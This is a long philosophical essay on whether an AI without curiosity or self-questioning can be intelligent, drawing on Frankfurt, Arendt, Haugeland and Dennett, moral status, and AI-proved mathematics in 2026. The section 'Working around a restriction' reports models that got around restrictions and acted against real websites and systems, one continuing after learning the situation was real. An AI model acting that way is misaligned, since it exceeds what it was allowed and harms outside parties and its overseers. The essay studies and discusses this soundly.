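Here S is the system's state, A is its action and S′ is what happens next. H is the uncertainty about each of these, in bits. MI is how much knowing the state and action reduces the uncertainty about the result. Suppose the state and action are each as unpredictable as a coin toss, and a light comes on only when the two match. H is then 1 bit for each of the three. The state and action together determine whether the light comes on, so MI is also 1 bit and P is 1 ÷ 3. If a fault made the light flicker at random, P would fall to 0.

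The researchers disturbed a simulated running robot in 168 trials, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to its senses. A monitor that tracked P and related quantities detected 89.3% of the disturbances, while one that tracked only the robot's reward detected 44.0%. The first monitor was also about four times faster, because rewards fall only after failures have built up.

This is good evidence that a fallible system benefits from monitoring more than its score. It isn't evidence that a system without such a monitor lacks intelligence, because the researchers built that into their definition before the test. Their monitor is a separate module that uses statistics, without any understanding of what the robot is doing. The theory also requires learning and adaptation, so it doesn't imply that adding the module makes the robot intelligent. But it does imply that a system that learned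 and adapted perfectly would be unintelligent if it never measured its own performance, which is hard to accept when measuring could not have improved anything.

### Why checking an aim is different

Checking an answer helps with almost any goal, but asking whether the goal is worth pursuing usually doesn't help achieve it. Suppose an assistant's only goal is to get an invoice paid by Friday. It has a reason to find out whether the client has changed banks, but not whether the charge is fair, if the client will pay either way. A value-of-information calculation would assign zero value to learning whether the charge is fair, because knowing this wouldn't help get the invoice paid.

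An assistant told to send an invoice would question the order if it had the wider goal of keeping its owner's business honest, because it would then matter whether the charge was fair. But nothing would lead it to question that wider goal. Greater competence will therefore make a system better at catching its own mistakes without ever making it examine its final aims. Someone who thinks intelligence includes examining those aims can't appeal to performance, and needs to explain in some other way what the system lacks.

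### Frankfurt's wanton

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt observes that people want things and also want to have some desires and not others. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish that she didn't. For Frankfurt, the most important of these wants is the second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. He distinguishes this from mere curiosity about a desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, so as to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it.

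Frankfurt calls someone a "wanton" if he has no second-order volitions, meaning he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt compares two addicts with the same craving. One hates his addiction and fights it, and when he gives in he can say that a force other than his own will moved him. The other addict is a wanton. He may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he follows. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons.

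Frankfurt says explicitly that a wanton can reason very well. The wanton addict may deliberate skilfully about how to get the drug, but it never occurs to him to ask whether he wants to be moved by this desire. On Frankfurt's view, he is therefore not a person. A creature must be able to reason to be a person, because it needs reason to become critically aware of its own will, but reason alone is not enough.

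If we treat its tasks as its desires, the uncurious system looks like a wanton who reasons extraordinarily well. Suppose the owner tells the assistant to keep costs down and her business partner tells it to book the fastest train. It can ask which of them has priority, or follow a rule about whose orders come first, but it will not side with either. The comparison is imperfect because the wanton's desires arise in him while the assistant gets its aims from other people, but Frankfurt's test doesn't depend on where a desire came from. Parents and teachers give children many of their aims, and the children become persons partly by endorsing some and rejecting others.

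Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that a second-order volition is just one more desire, with no better claim than the craving to represent what the person really wants. If it needs the support of a third-order desire, that desire will need support too, which leads to a regress much like Ryle's. Frankfurt's first answer was that a person can commit herself decisively to a desire, which leaves no further question to settle. In a later essay, "Identification and Wholeheartedness", he compared this to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column may do it again to make sure, but she can stop without being arbitrary when she has no remaining doubt.

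The comparison helps but doesn't remove the difficulty. The sum has a correct total, and her confidence is a sign that she has found it. It is much less clear what wholehearted commitment to an aim indicates, since people have committed wholeheartedly to terrible things.

### Arendt, Eichmann and Stangneth

Hannah Arendt drew a similar distinction between being intelligent and examining one's aims from the case of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps. She reported on his 1961 trial in Jerusalem and published *Eichmann in Jerusalem* in 1963. She had expected a monster but saw a man who spoke in clichés and seemed unable to look at anything from another person's point of view. She wrote that he was not stupid, and that "sheer thoughtlessness" had predisposed him to his crimes.

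In "Thinking and Moral Considerations" (1971), Hannah Arendt distinguished thinking from the pursuit of knowledge, which ends when one has the answer. Thinking in her sense is a silent conversation with oneself about what things mean, and it produces no results that one can use. She thought that highly intelligent people could be incapable of it. She also suggested that it might restrain people from doing evil, because people who talk with themselves would not want to commit murder and then have to live with a murderer.

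The uncurious system never has this conversation unprompted. By Arendt's account, Eichmann couldn't see the deportations as his victims saw them. The system could describe the victims' situation accurately and in detail, explain what the trains were for, and give every reason for stopping them. But unless someone asked about these things, it would draw up the timetable. That is arguably more disturbing than an inability to think, and it can't be explained by a lack of any understanding that a task could test.

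Historians have since challenged Arendt's description of Eichmann. *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (published in German in 2011), by the philosopher Bettina Stangneth, draws on his writings from Argentina and the long interviews he gave there in 1957 to Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. Arendt had seen only part of this material. These sources show a committed Nazi who argues for his beliefs, takes pride in his work and regrets that the killing was incomplete. Stangneth concludes that the dull official seen at his trial was largely a role he played to save his life.

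Some of Arendt's defenders, including the political theorist Roger Berkowitz, reply that a fanatic can be thoughtless in her sense, because he may write hundreds of pages about his ideology without ever seriously questioning it. That is a fair reading of Arendt, but it makes thoughtlessness much harder to detect, since a person can argue at almost any length and still be thoughtless. Stangneth's evidence still seems to refute the popular picture of Eichmann as a mere functionary who never considered what he was serving.

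If she is right, Eichmann is a poor model for the uncurious system, and he was not a wanton in Frankfurt's sense. He endorsed his hatred and wanted it to drive his actions, so he had what Frankfurt requires of a person, and it made him worse. An agent that examines its aims may confirm bad ones, so adding this ability to a machine would not by itself make it good.

### Intelligence, personhood or responsibility

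In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates cleverness, the ability to hit whatever target one has set, from practical wisdom, which also requires the right target. He thought that nobody could be practically wise without being good. The uncurious system is as clever as possible in this sense. Someone who counts practical wisdom as part of intelligence can reasonably say that the system lacks that part. But Eichmann, as Stangneth describes him, also lacked practical wisdom even though he reflected, so the habit of questioning one's aims can't be what he and the system both lack.

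Frankfurt's wanton can plan and argue as well as anyone, but he doesn't care which of his motives he acts on. The same indifference in the uncurious system is a good reason to deny that it is a person in Frankfurt's sense, though whether its interests count morally is a separate question. It gives no reason to deny that the system is intelligent, and Frankfurt didn't think it made the wanton unintelligent.

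Arendt and the court both treated Eichmann's case as a question of responsibility. Arendt never offered his thoughtlessness as an excuse, and she supported the death sentence. She rejected the defence that he had been a cog in a machine, since a court can ask a man why he became a cog or went on being one. Asking this presupposes that he could have stopped to think and refused.

The uncurious system would never refuse an order, but it would make little sense to blame it for this, because nothing in it could have prompted it to reconsider. The people who set a wicked task would be to blame, and perhaps also those who built a system that would carry it out.

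## Whether anything has to matter to an intelligent system

Blaming the uncurious system would be pointless for another reason, which is that it presumably wouldn't mind. Some philosophers think that a system to which nothing matters can't be intelligent either. At its strongest, their argument has three steps:

1. To be intelligent about something, a system must be answerable to it, meaning that the thing itself determines whether the system is right.
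2. A system is answerable to something only if it cares whether it is right.
3. The uncurious system cares about nothing.

If all three are true, the office assistant isn't intelligent about trains, invoices or lemmas, however well it deals with them. The argument gives a reason why thinking should depend on caring. When a map of Lyon is inaccurate, the people who drew it or relied on it have made a mistake, but the map hasn't. On this argument, a computer that cares about nothing doesn't make mistakes either.

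### "Computers don't give a damn"

In a 1979 essay on what it takes to understand ordinary language, the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." Lancaster University's lecture notes *The Prospects for AI* retell one of his examples, about a friend whose white rat followed her around the campus. One day a dog scared the rat and it ran up the inside of her trousers, where she could have squashed it by taking a step. She had to take her trousers down in public to get it out, which she did "very sheepishly", and the onlookers clapped.

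Different German words for "sheepish" suggest that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought a translator could choose the right one only by seeing that the incident being described was embarrassing, and that only a being with a self to protect can understand embarrassment.

As a prediction about what machines will fail to do, Haugeland's claim looks doubtful now. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, accepts that language models can resolve ambiguous sentences, use common sense and follow a story whose details make sense only in light of the plot, which were the other hurdles in Haugeland's essay. The uncurious system would by definition choose the right German word. It would also pass Haugeland's proposed test, which was whether a reader can use a text to answer the questions that competent people could answer from it. So either the translation doesn't require a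 self that can be embarrassed, or the system has such a self and something does matter to it.

Lemelin avoids this choice by arguing that caring changes what people's abilities are, rather than being an addition to abilities they share with machines. A person's reading and a model's processing therefore differ in kind, even when the results match. On his account, to give a damn is to be able to take responsibility. A biologist who studies cell division has to meet the standards of her field, but she also has to stay open to the possibility that its whole framework is wrong, even though giving it up might mean losing her sense of who she is.

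The system could also abandon a framework if its task required it, and it would lose nothing by doing so. It's hard to see why having nothing to lose would make its conclusions depend less on what the evidence shows about the cells. Scientists who have built their lives on a theory sometimes defend it long after the evidence counts against it, so a personal stake can make people worse at revising their views to fit the evidence. Lemelin could reply that these scientists fail to take responsibility. But then what matters is revising one's views to fit the evidence, and he would still have to show that this requires a personal stake.

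Haugeland's own claim was narrower, because he made an exception for "a few highly restricted domains", such as playing chess, analysing mass spectra and making airline reservations. Booking a train to Lyon is surely similar enough to count. He also wrote that machines lacked a personality "at present", so he was not ruling out a machine that cared.

### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing whom Haugeland influenced, developed the complaint in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by distinguishing reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from judgment. Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes his description of judgment as deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". On this account, a system with judgment can tell appearance from reality, and "that difference must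 matter, to it."

*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes an example that illustrates Smith's view. Someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in its slot, but a trickster swaps the stick just before the copying starts. The computer copies the file onto the wrong stick. Smith's point is that it not only fails to notice the swap but has no way to distinguish the intended stick from whatever happens to be in the slot.

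This is a fair description of a copy command, but not of the office assistant. If the owner wanted the file on her own stick, the assistant could check the serial number before it started. A trickster who forged the number would fool the assistant, but he would also fool the owner. If the assistant learned of the swap, it would treat the task as unfinished and try to get the file back. Smith said that a system with judgment "defers", which Keer explains as knowing that the world takes precedence when a representation doesn't match it. The assistant would behave that way, so the remaining question is whether the difference matters to it.

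Smith also compared judgment to practical wisdom and even virtue, and said people lack judgment when they fail to uphold justice. Keer found it hard to tell whether he was describing a definite mechanism or using a placeholder for a future theory. Her doubt seems justified, because a system could keep track of a USB stick without caring about it, or care about it without being just.

Mitchell quotes Smith as writing that no current approach to AI would lead to "genuine intelligence", but one of his abstracts calls reckoning and judgment "two kinds of intelligence". By that wording, a system that reckons perfectly but has no judgment has only one of the two kinds.

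### A pebble in the shoe

In *Rage against the machine*, the philosopher Alva Noë argues that to think is to resist. He says people always have a pebble in the shoe, and that this irritation is the source of everything they care about. Someone learning the piano has to adapt her posture and hands to the instrument. She never fully can, and music comes out of the struggle. People also argue about words while they use them, which changes the language. Noë writes that computers "don't have concerns of their own, and they make no new games."

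Of the three versions, Noë's best fits the uncurious system, which never pushes back against anything. But his evidence is about people. He says a game in which no player could ever be sick with nerves would not be recognisable as a human game. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a player without nerves plays unintelligently. His remark about new games is also open to question, since the Claude agents on the simulated island invented versions of basketball and bowling, although a file had told them they were curious.

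Noë has also described intelligence as "an appropriate and autonomous responsiveness to the world around us" (quoted in *AI as applied philosophy*, 2011). The uncurious system is as responsive as its tasks require, so only "autonomous" is in doubt. In a later column, NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?*, he wrote that the big problem for AI is autonomy and not really intelligence, and that even the most primitive organism seems to have interests of its own, such as light and food. If so, a bacterium has more at stake than any computer, but it can't do tasks such as booking a train. Having something at stake is clearly not enough for much intelligence, though it may still be necessary.

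### Whether correcting errors is a way of caring

A thermostat reliably corrects the temperature of a room and cares about nothing, so correcting errors can't be enough for caring. The assistant also makes an effort to check its beliefs, and it changes its plan when they turn out to be false. Suppose the hotel's website shows "booking confirmed" but no email arrives. A system that aimed only to look successful would stop at the message. The assistant phones the hotel, learns that it has no reservation, and books a room elsewhere.

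If this is what it means to care whether one is right, the assistant cares for as long as the task lasts, and the claim that it cares about nothing is false. If caring also requires minding being wrong, or having a self at stake, the assistant may well lack it. But then someone has to explain why a system must care in that sense to be answerable. An accountant who checks her figures only because she is paid for correct ones is still answerable to the figures.

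A defender of the argument could reply that the accountant wants the money for something, and that her reasons eventually end in something that matters to her, while the assistant's end in an order. This difference is real and explains why each of them tries to get a correct answer, but it doesn't affect whether the ledger or the hotel's records can prove them wrong.

The system's definition rules out only curiosity and self-questioning, so the claim that it cares about nothing also goes too far. It could still be eager to please its owner or dread failing her. It could have strong desires without caring which of them it acted on, like the beings Harry Frankfurt calls wantons.

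### Intelligence or understanding

Haugeland and Lemelin both draw conclusions about understanding, which may not be the same as intelligence. Haugeland linked the two by arguing that language is a good test of a machine's intelligence, since nobody can understand a text without understanding its topic. Haselager (2024), in *From Angels to Artificial Agents?*, instead separates smartness, the capacity to solve problems, from a grasp of what the problems are about, and he thinks that progress in one need not bring progress in the other.

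Haselager's evidence that chatbots understand nothing is out of date. He told one that he had lost control over his fingers, and it suggested that he look for them on a hand. But his distinction between being smart and understanding doesn't depend on that example. If he is right to make it, the argument from caring could show that the uncurious system understands nothing without showing that it is any less smart.

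Indifferent people are also a problem for the argument. Imagine a mathematician who, after an illness, no longer cares about anything. She solves the problems a nurse puts in front of her because that is less trouble than refusing. Her solutions are always right, though she doesn't mind whether they are. People who knew her would say that something terrible had happened to her, but they would hardly say that she had stopped being intelligent.

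Haugeland's defenders could reply that she learned mathematics when she still cared, and that she may have kept the capacity to care. Testing this would require someone who had been like this from birth, which is much harder to imagine, though Kant seems to have done so. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, quotes a lecture in which Kant supposes that rational beings lose the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. Kant says they "would cognize all objects without being moved by them", so in his view they would lose their motives but keep their knowledge.

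### Competence without comprehension

According to NHPR's column, the philosopher Daniel Dennett credited Charles Darwin and Alan Turing with the same discovery, that competence doesn't require comprehension. Natural selection produces wings without knowing anything about flight, and a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what a number is. In his 2017 book, *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett argued that comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of competences.

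For example, the assistant might know only that few trains run on a public holiday. Or it might also know that banks close, that other countries have different holidays, and that an invoice due that day will probably be paid late. It might be able to explain how the holiday came about and why some people object to it. On Dennett's view, each of these abilities adds to its comprehension of public holidays, and comprehension requires no separate ingredient.

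Dennett thought philosophers resist this picture partly as a matter of taste. In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, he recalls a 1978 debate in which the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked a program for understanding conversation. Chomsky eventually conceded that human comprehension might consist of hundreds or thousands of makeshift devices working together, but said this would be a shame because psychology would then not be "interesting". The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky answered that psychology might turn out to be like engineering.

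The story doesn't show that comprehension is built this way, but anyone who thinks that caring is also needed has to say what it contributes. Lemelin makes this harder for himself by granting that there is no sign of a limit in principle on what language models can produce. If he is right about that, no performance test could show what difference caring makes, and the case for it has to rest entirely on an analysis of what "understanding" means.

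The philosopher Luciano Floridi starts from much the same facts as Dennett but refuses to call AI intelligent. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the announcement of a lecture by Floridi, describes AI as a new kind of agency, in which systems act effectively and solve problems "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". He thinks we have always assumed that acting intelligently requires being intelligent, and that AI proves this assumption wrong.

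Dennett and Floridi could agree about everything that happened when the assistant booked the train, including that it found the right one without needing any insight beforehand. But Dennett would say that its competence amounts to some degree of comprehension, while Floridi would say that it has competence without comprehension. Striano remarks in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether solving problems is the same as intelligence probably depends on how one defines intelligence, which seems right for the train booking.

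The lemma is a harder case for Floridi. A system that finds the step where a proof fails and repairs it is doing what mathematicians ordinarily call reasoning. If this isn't "genuine" reasoning, he needs to say what genuine reasoning would add, and he would then face the same difficulty as Lemelin.

van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, turns his view around. She disagrees that the models are free of intelligence, but questions whether they are agents, because she reserves that word for something that things can be "up to". In the uncurious system's case, it is up to the assistant which train to book, but not whether to book one. So the same assistant could be an agent without intelligence for Floridi, and for van Lier something with intelligence whose agency is in doubt.

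### Feeling, agency and moral status

Whether anything matters to a system bears more directly on its moral status than on its intelligence. A being with moral status counts for its own sake. It might have that status because it can feel, so its life can go well or badly for it, or because it is an agent with goals and projects that others can respect or thwart. In people, feeling and agency nearly always go together.

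Chalmers distinguishes having goals from having feelings by describing imaginary beings he calls Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They are conscious, and they perceive, think and act, but they never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or distress. A Vulcan can still have projects, such as working to advance science because she judges it important, though success will bring her no joy. To support this, Chalmers cites neuroscientists who distinguish wanting from liking and argue that either can occur without the other.

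Chalmers then imagines a runaway trolley that will kill either one human or five Vulcans. He thinks killing the Vulcans would be wrong, and that killing even one to save an hour's drive would be "monstrous". He also argues that it would be appalling to say that people with very faint feelings matter much less than everyone else. But if they matter just as much, it is puzzling how the tiny step from faint feelings to none could make a huge moral difference.

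Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, holds that only beings with some capacity for pleasure or displeasure have moral status. This excludes Vulcans, imagined beings who feel neither. He answers the objection that killing a Vulcan for one's own convenience would be monstrous by saying that destroying a rainforest for the same reason would be too. The rainforest matters because of what it does for beings that can feel, and a Vulcan might matter in the same way. He also warns that people tend to picture Vulcans as still having some feeling. An injured motorcyclist whose senses are completely numb can still be pleased that he survived, but a true Vulcan couldn't be.

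The comparison with the rainforest is less convincing if the Vulcan is a hermit whom nobody will ever meet or miss. Killing her still seems to wrong her. Smithies's warning may explain this impression, since it is very hard to imagine a hermit who minds nothing, including her own death. *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) suggests an intermediate position, that perhaps nothing in a Vulcan's life is good or bad for her, but this lack may itself be bad for her. Others would then have strong reasons to give her feelings if they could.

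If a Vulcan's projects give her moral status, it isn't obvious why she must also be conscious to have it. Philosophers use "zombie" for a being that behaves like a person but has no experiences, and a zombie could arguably have projects too. Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, thinks that Vulcans give us reason to require only consciousness for moral status, not feeling, but that trying to explain why consciousness is required casts doubt on that requirement too. Delon, in *Agential value*, argues that AI systems could have moral status even if they aren't sentient.

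Chalmers is inclined to think that zombies don't matter, but he isn't sure. If he had to kill either one conscious chicken or a planet of zombies, he would kill the chicken. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken would make a thousand zombies worth one chicken.

The table applies these views to two versions of the uncurious system, one that feels nothing and one that suffers when it fails.

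| | Smithies: needs pleasure or displeasure | Chalmers: needs consciousness | Agency view: needs projects of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan | No status | Status | Status |
| Zombie with projects | No status | Probably no status | Status |
| Uncurious system, not conscious | No status | Probably no status | Doubtful |
| Uncurious system that suffers | Status | Status | Doubtful |

Agency gives the system only a weak claim, because it has goals only while it has a task. If the owner cancels her trip, the assistant stops looking for trains without losing any project of its own. By contrast, a Vulcan scientist whose laboratory closed would lose something she judged worth doing.

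The definition of the system doesn't determine whether it can feel, so things might still matter to it through feeling. People with severe depression can lose interest in everything around them and still suffer terribly, so a lack of curiosity isn't evidence that the system doesn't feel.

Intelligence doesn't prove that a system feels anything either. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) reports the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that consciousness is inseparable from biological life. If Seth is right, a computer could prove every theorem anyone gave it and feel nothing. Other researchers answer that life is a kind of computation. Both sides can accept that the computer proves the theorems, so its proofs won't settle the dispute.

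If the assistant did suffer, its owner might never find out by watching it. It wouldn't complain, because no task called for a complaint, and it would never refuse an order. She would have to ask, and the uncurious system would tell her the truth if it had any way of knowing whether it suffered. But a real language model has learned from human writing how people talk about pain, so its answer would be poor evidence either way.

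## What such a system is useful for, and the danger of taking it for more

The usefulness of a system without curiosity or self-questioning depends heavily on what people ask it to do. Suppose someone asks such an assistant to book a hotel for June, but her conference is in July. If the booking is the whole task, the assistant books a good room for the wrong month. If the task is to get her to the conference, it catches the mistake.

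### When not questioning costs little

A system that doesn't question its task does little harm when the task is well specified, someone can check the result, and people can undo mistakes. The owner's lemma meets all these conditions. She can state it exactly, a computer can check the proof, and if the proof is wrong she can delete it, having lost only an afternoon. The invoices are riskier. She can specify and check the amounts, but once 200 clients have received a wrong bill, she can't undo the mistake and can only apologise.

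To some extent, one condition can make up for another. The expected loss per task is roughly the chance that the order has a flaw, times the chance that nobody catches it in time, times the cost of a missed flaw. If 3% of orders have a flaw, checks miss a fifth of them, and each missed flaw costs $500, the loss is 0.03 × 0.2 × 500, or $3 a task. If each missed flaw cost only $5 to fix, the loss would be 3 cents. With no checks and no way to undo mistakes, it would be $15.

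These conditions often fail together, though. A task like "improve relations with clients" is hard to specify, so the result is hard to check, and a client who takes offence may never come back.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics meets the conditions unusually well. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply, but according to the conjecture they can't stay that way, so they are much less concentrated at a typical moment than at their peak. Others proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that the models found the proof on 18 October and that by the next day there was a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

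A result about minimum spanning trees followed a month later. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable that will join a group of towns. A method known since 1995 finds one in average time proportional to the number of links, but it makes random choices. Lecture notes from the University of Alberta list finding an equally fast method without random choices as an open problem. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) gave such a method in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them.

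In both cases people had set the question years before, as they had for other famous results, and it was people's curiosity and rivalry that started the work. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls posing that conjecture about quantum computing with Andris Ambainis in 2009. The Clay Mathematics Institute put the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, on its list of million-dollar problems in 2000, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI set its model to work on the remaining problems on that list after its researchers heard rumours that two had been solved.

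Even persistence can come from a system's instructions. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol not to give up on the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks, and that the model then proved it.

A system may not need to know which problems are promising, either, if each attempt takes little computation and failures do no harm. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so roughly one attempt in eleven led to a result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. When results take so little computation, people can hand over a long list of questions they want answered.

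### What a proof checker doesn't check

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but not that it is the statement people wanted proved. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the typed statements matched the original problems. If one did not match, its proof would be valid but would solve the wrong problem, much as a booking might be for June instead of July.

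A proof can also be correct without people being able to follow it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes a Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which tasks are hard for computers, that apparently no human had understood when it came out. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, and she could not read the paper without AI help. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complains that another paper explains the routine steps at length but introduces the crucial idea without comment. A Lean proof existed, but it did not help him understand.

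In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood says the AI tends to present every idea as its own, even when very similar ideas are in the literature. If a human who knew of the earlier work did this, she would call it professional malpractice.

A mathematician asked to prove a theorem would usually write the proof clearly and credit others' work without being told to. The uncurious system would do these things only if someone made them part of the task.

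Such a system would also miss some discoveries. After OpenAI's Astra model solved ten major open problems in the summer, people gave the same problems to other models, and some could solve one or more of them too, but nobody had asked them before. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, includes the comment that the barrier is often as simple as "asking the right question". Missed discoveries are easy to overlook because they never show up as errors.

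### The price of asking

Suppose the owner gives her assistant 1,000 instructions a year, and 30 of them have a flaw such as a wrong date. Each question costs her $2 in time. If the assistant asks about the 100 most doubtful instructions, it catches 24 of the flaws. The table compares this with never asking and with asking about everything, assuming a question always exposes the flaw.

| | Questions | Flaws missed | Total cost at $500 a flaw | Total cost at $5 a flaw |
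|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 30 | $15,000 | $150 |
| Asks about the most doubtful 100 | 100 | 6 | $3,200 | $230 |
| Asks about every task | 1,000 | 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Never asking is the best policy if a flaw costs $5, because the questions cost more than the mistakes, but it is by far the worst if a flaw costs $500. The 100 questions cost $200 and prevent 24 flaws, so they are worth asking once a flaw costs more than about $8.33. Asking about the other 900 tasks costs another $1,800 and prevents only six more flaws, so it is worth doing only if each flaw costs more than $300. Even that assumes the owner would read the thousandth question as carefully as the first, which she probably wouldn't.

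Most of the saving comes from asking about the right orders. A hundred questions about orders picked at random would catch about three flaws, and at $500 for each missed flaw, the total cost would be $13,700.

The owner can get most of this saving from the uncurious system by telling it to ask whenever a mistake is likely or expensive enough. But she first has to think of giving that instruction and know roughly what a mistake would cost her.

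### Whether models ask about unclear requests

Real models have tended to ask too few questions. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh et al., 2025) compared records of people talking to each other with records of people talking to AI assistants. The assistants were about a third as likely as people to ask for clarification. Conversations with an early misunderstanding were more likely to break down later.

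One reason may be that models fail to detect missing information. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang gave models problems that lacked exactly one necessary fact and had them choose the question that would supply it. Leading models did very well on school mathematics but were right only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning. They often chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve when given all the facts, so the ability to do a task doesn't guarantee the ability to detect a gap in the request.

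Training may also discourage questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi suggested in 2024 that when people rate a model's replies one at a time, they prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, so the model learns to guess what the user meant. They had raters judge replies by how the conversation would go afterwards, and models trained on those ratings became better at asking clarifying questions. This explanation fits the finding that models often let a false claim pass during a writing task even when they can correct it.

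All these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and the newest may well ask more questions. But counting the questions would not show whether they ask the ones that matter, because a chatbot can ask many that sound curious without ever asking whether the hotel should be for July.

### Working around a restriction

Sometimes a system should stop rather than carry on or guess. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude didn't stop and, during tests and internal use, took actions on real websites that nobody had intended. In most of these cases, it had met a restriction and found a way around it. Anthropic judged the effects on the outside world to be minimal.

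Anthropic had already reported more serious incidents in cybersecurity exercises. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the instructions described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. Some models then acted against real systems. Anthropic says that they never pursued a goal other than solving the exercise, and that in some cases they tried to stop. The false instruction only partly explains their behavior, because one model still went ahead when researchers altered the record to make it clearer that the situation was real.

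Nothing in either report suggests that the models wanted anything beyond the task. That should worry anyone who hopes that a system will be safe just because it has no ambitions. A human contractor usually takes a locked door as a sign to phone the client, but a system that treats the task as the only thing that counts might see the door as one more obstacle, like a website that crashes halfway through a booking.

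An uncurious system would have a reason to respect a restriction only if the restriction is part of its task. If its owner tells it to buy a train ticket "without using my partner's account", it fails the task by using that account. If she leaves this out because it seems too obvious to mention, the system has no reason of its own to avoid the account. Nobody can list every restriction in advance, so for serious ones she also needs a barrier the system can't get past, such as a password it doesn't have.

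### Proposals to build such systems on purpose

Several people have wanted AI that resembles the uncurious system, though they disagree about what to leave out. Dennett wanted to leave out the imitation of a person, arguing in an essay in *Possible Minds* (2019) that we need intelligent tools, not artificial colleagues. We can trust people's promises partly because someone who breaks them may lose her reputation or her freedom. A program that anyone can copy and restart has little to lose, so Dennett thought it should not have the standing of someone who makes promises. He also wanted its makers to avoid false humanising touches and to publicise its known weaknesses, much as drug advertisements list side effects. The office assistant could be such a tool if it didn't pretend to have feelings, such as looking forward to Lyon.

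In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI", which would give people information but leave the acting to them. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, but the user decides whether to drive that way. By this standard the assistant isn't a tool, because it buys the ticket itself.

Gwern objected in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete such tools. A system that waits for a person to approve each step is slower than one that doesn't, and in share trading it would be too slow to compete. Gwern also thought the tools would be less intelligent. Choosing what to calculate, which data to look at and which experiment to run next are all actions, and a system that learns to make these choices well will learn faster.

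Events have mostly supported this objection. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with about 10,000 autonomous agents, not with a program that displayed suggestions. But Gwern argues against systems that don't act, and his argument gives no reason to make an agent curious.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed achieving general intelligence through a collection of services instead of a single all-purpose agent. Each service would do a limited job with limited time and resources, and some would develop new services. One might book the hotel while another checked the dates against the conference programme, which would catch the mistake about June. Companies now run AI in many limited sessions, much as he described. But they often use the same model in all of them, so the service that checks the booking may have the same blind spots as the one that made it.

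Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, goes furthest by proposing a system without goals. In 2025, he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI". One part would form theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. The system would not act in the world or try to please anyone. It could also guard an AI agent by estimating the chance of serious harm before each action, which would go ahead only if the estimate was below a set limit.

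Scientist AI would handle doubt in nearly the opposite way to the uncurious system. It would take no actions, but it would keep several theories open and never be completely sure of any. The two might work well together, since Scientist AI could supply the doubt that the other system lacks. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. It planned to show that the method works on a small scale and then seek funding for a much larger version. The leading models in late 2026 are still agents trained partly by reward, the design Bengio wants to avoid. Gwern's objection also applies to Scientist AI, because a system that can't choose its own experiments has to learn from what others decide to observe.

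### Taking the system for more than it is

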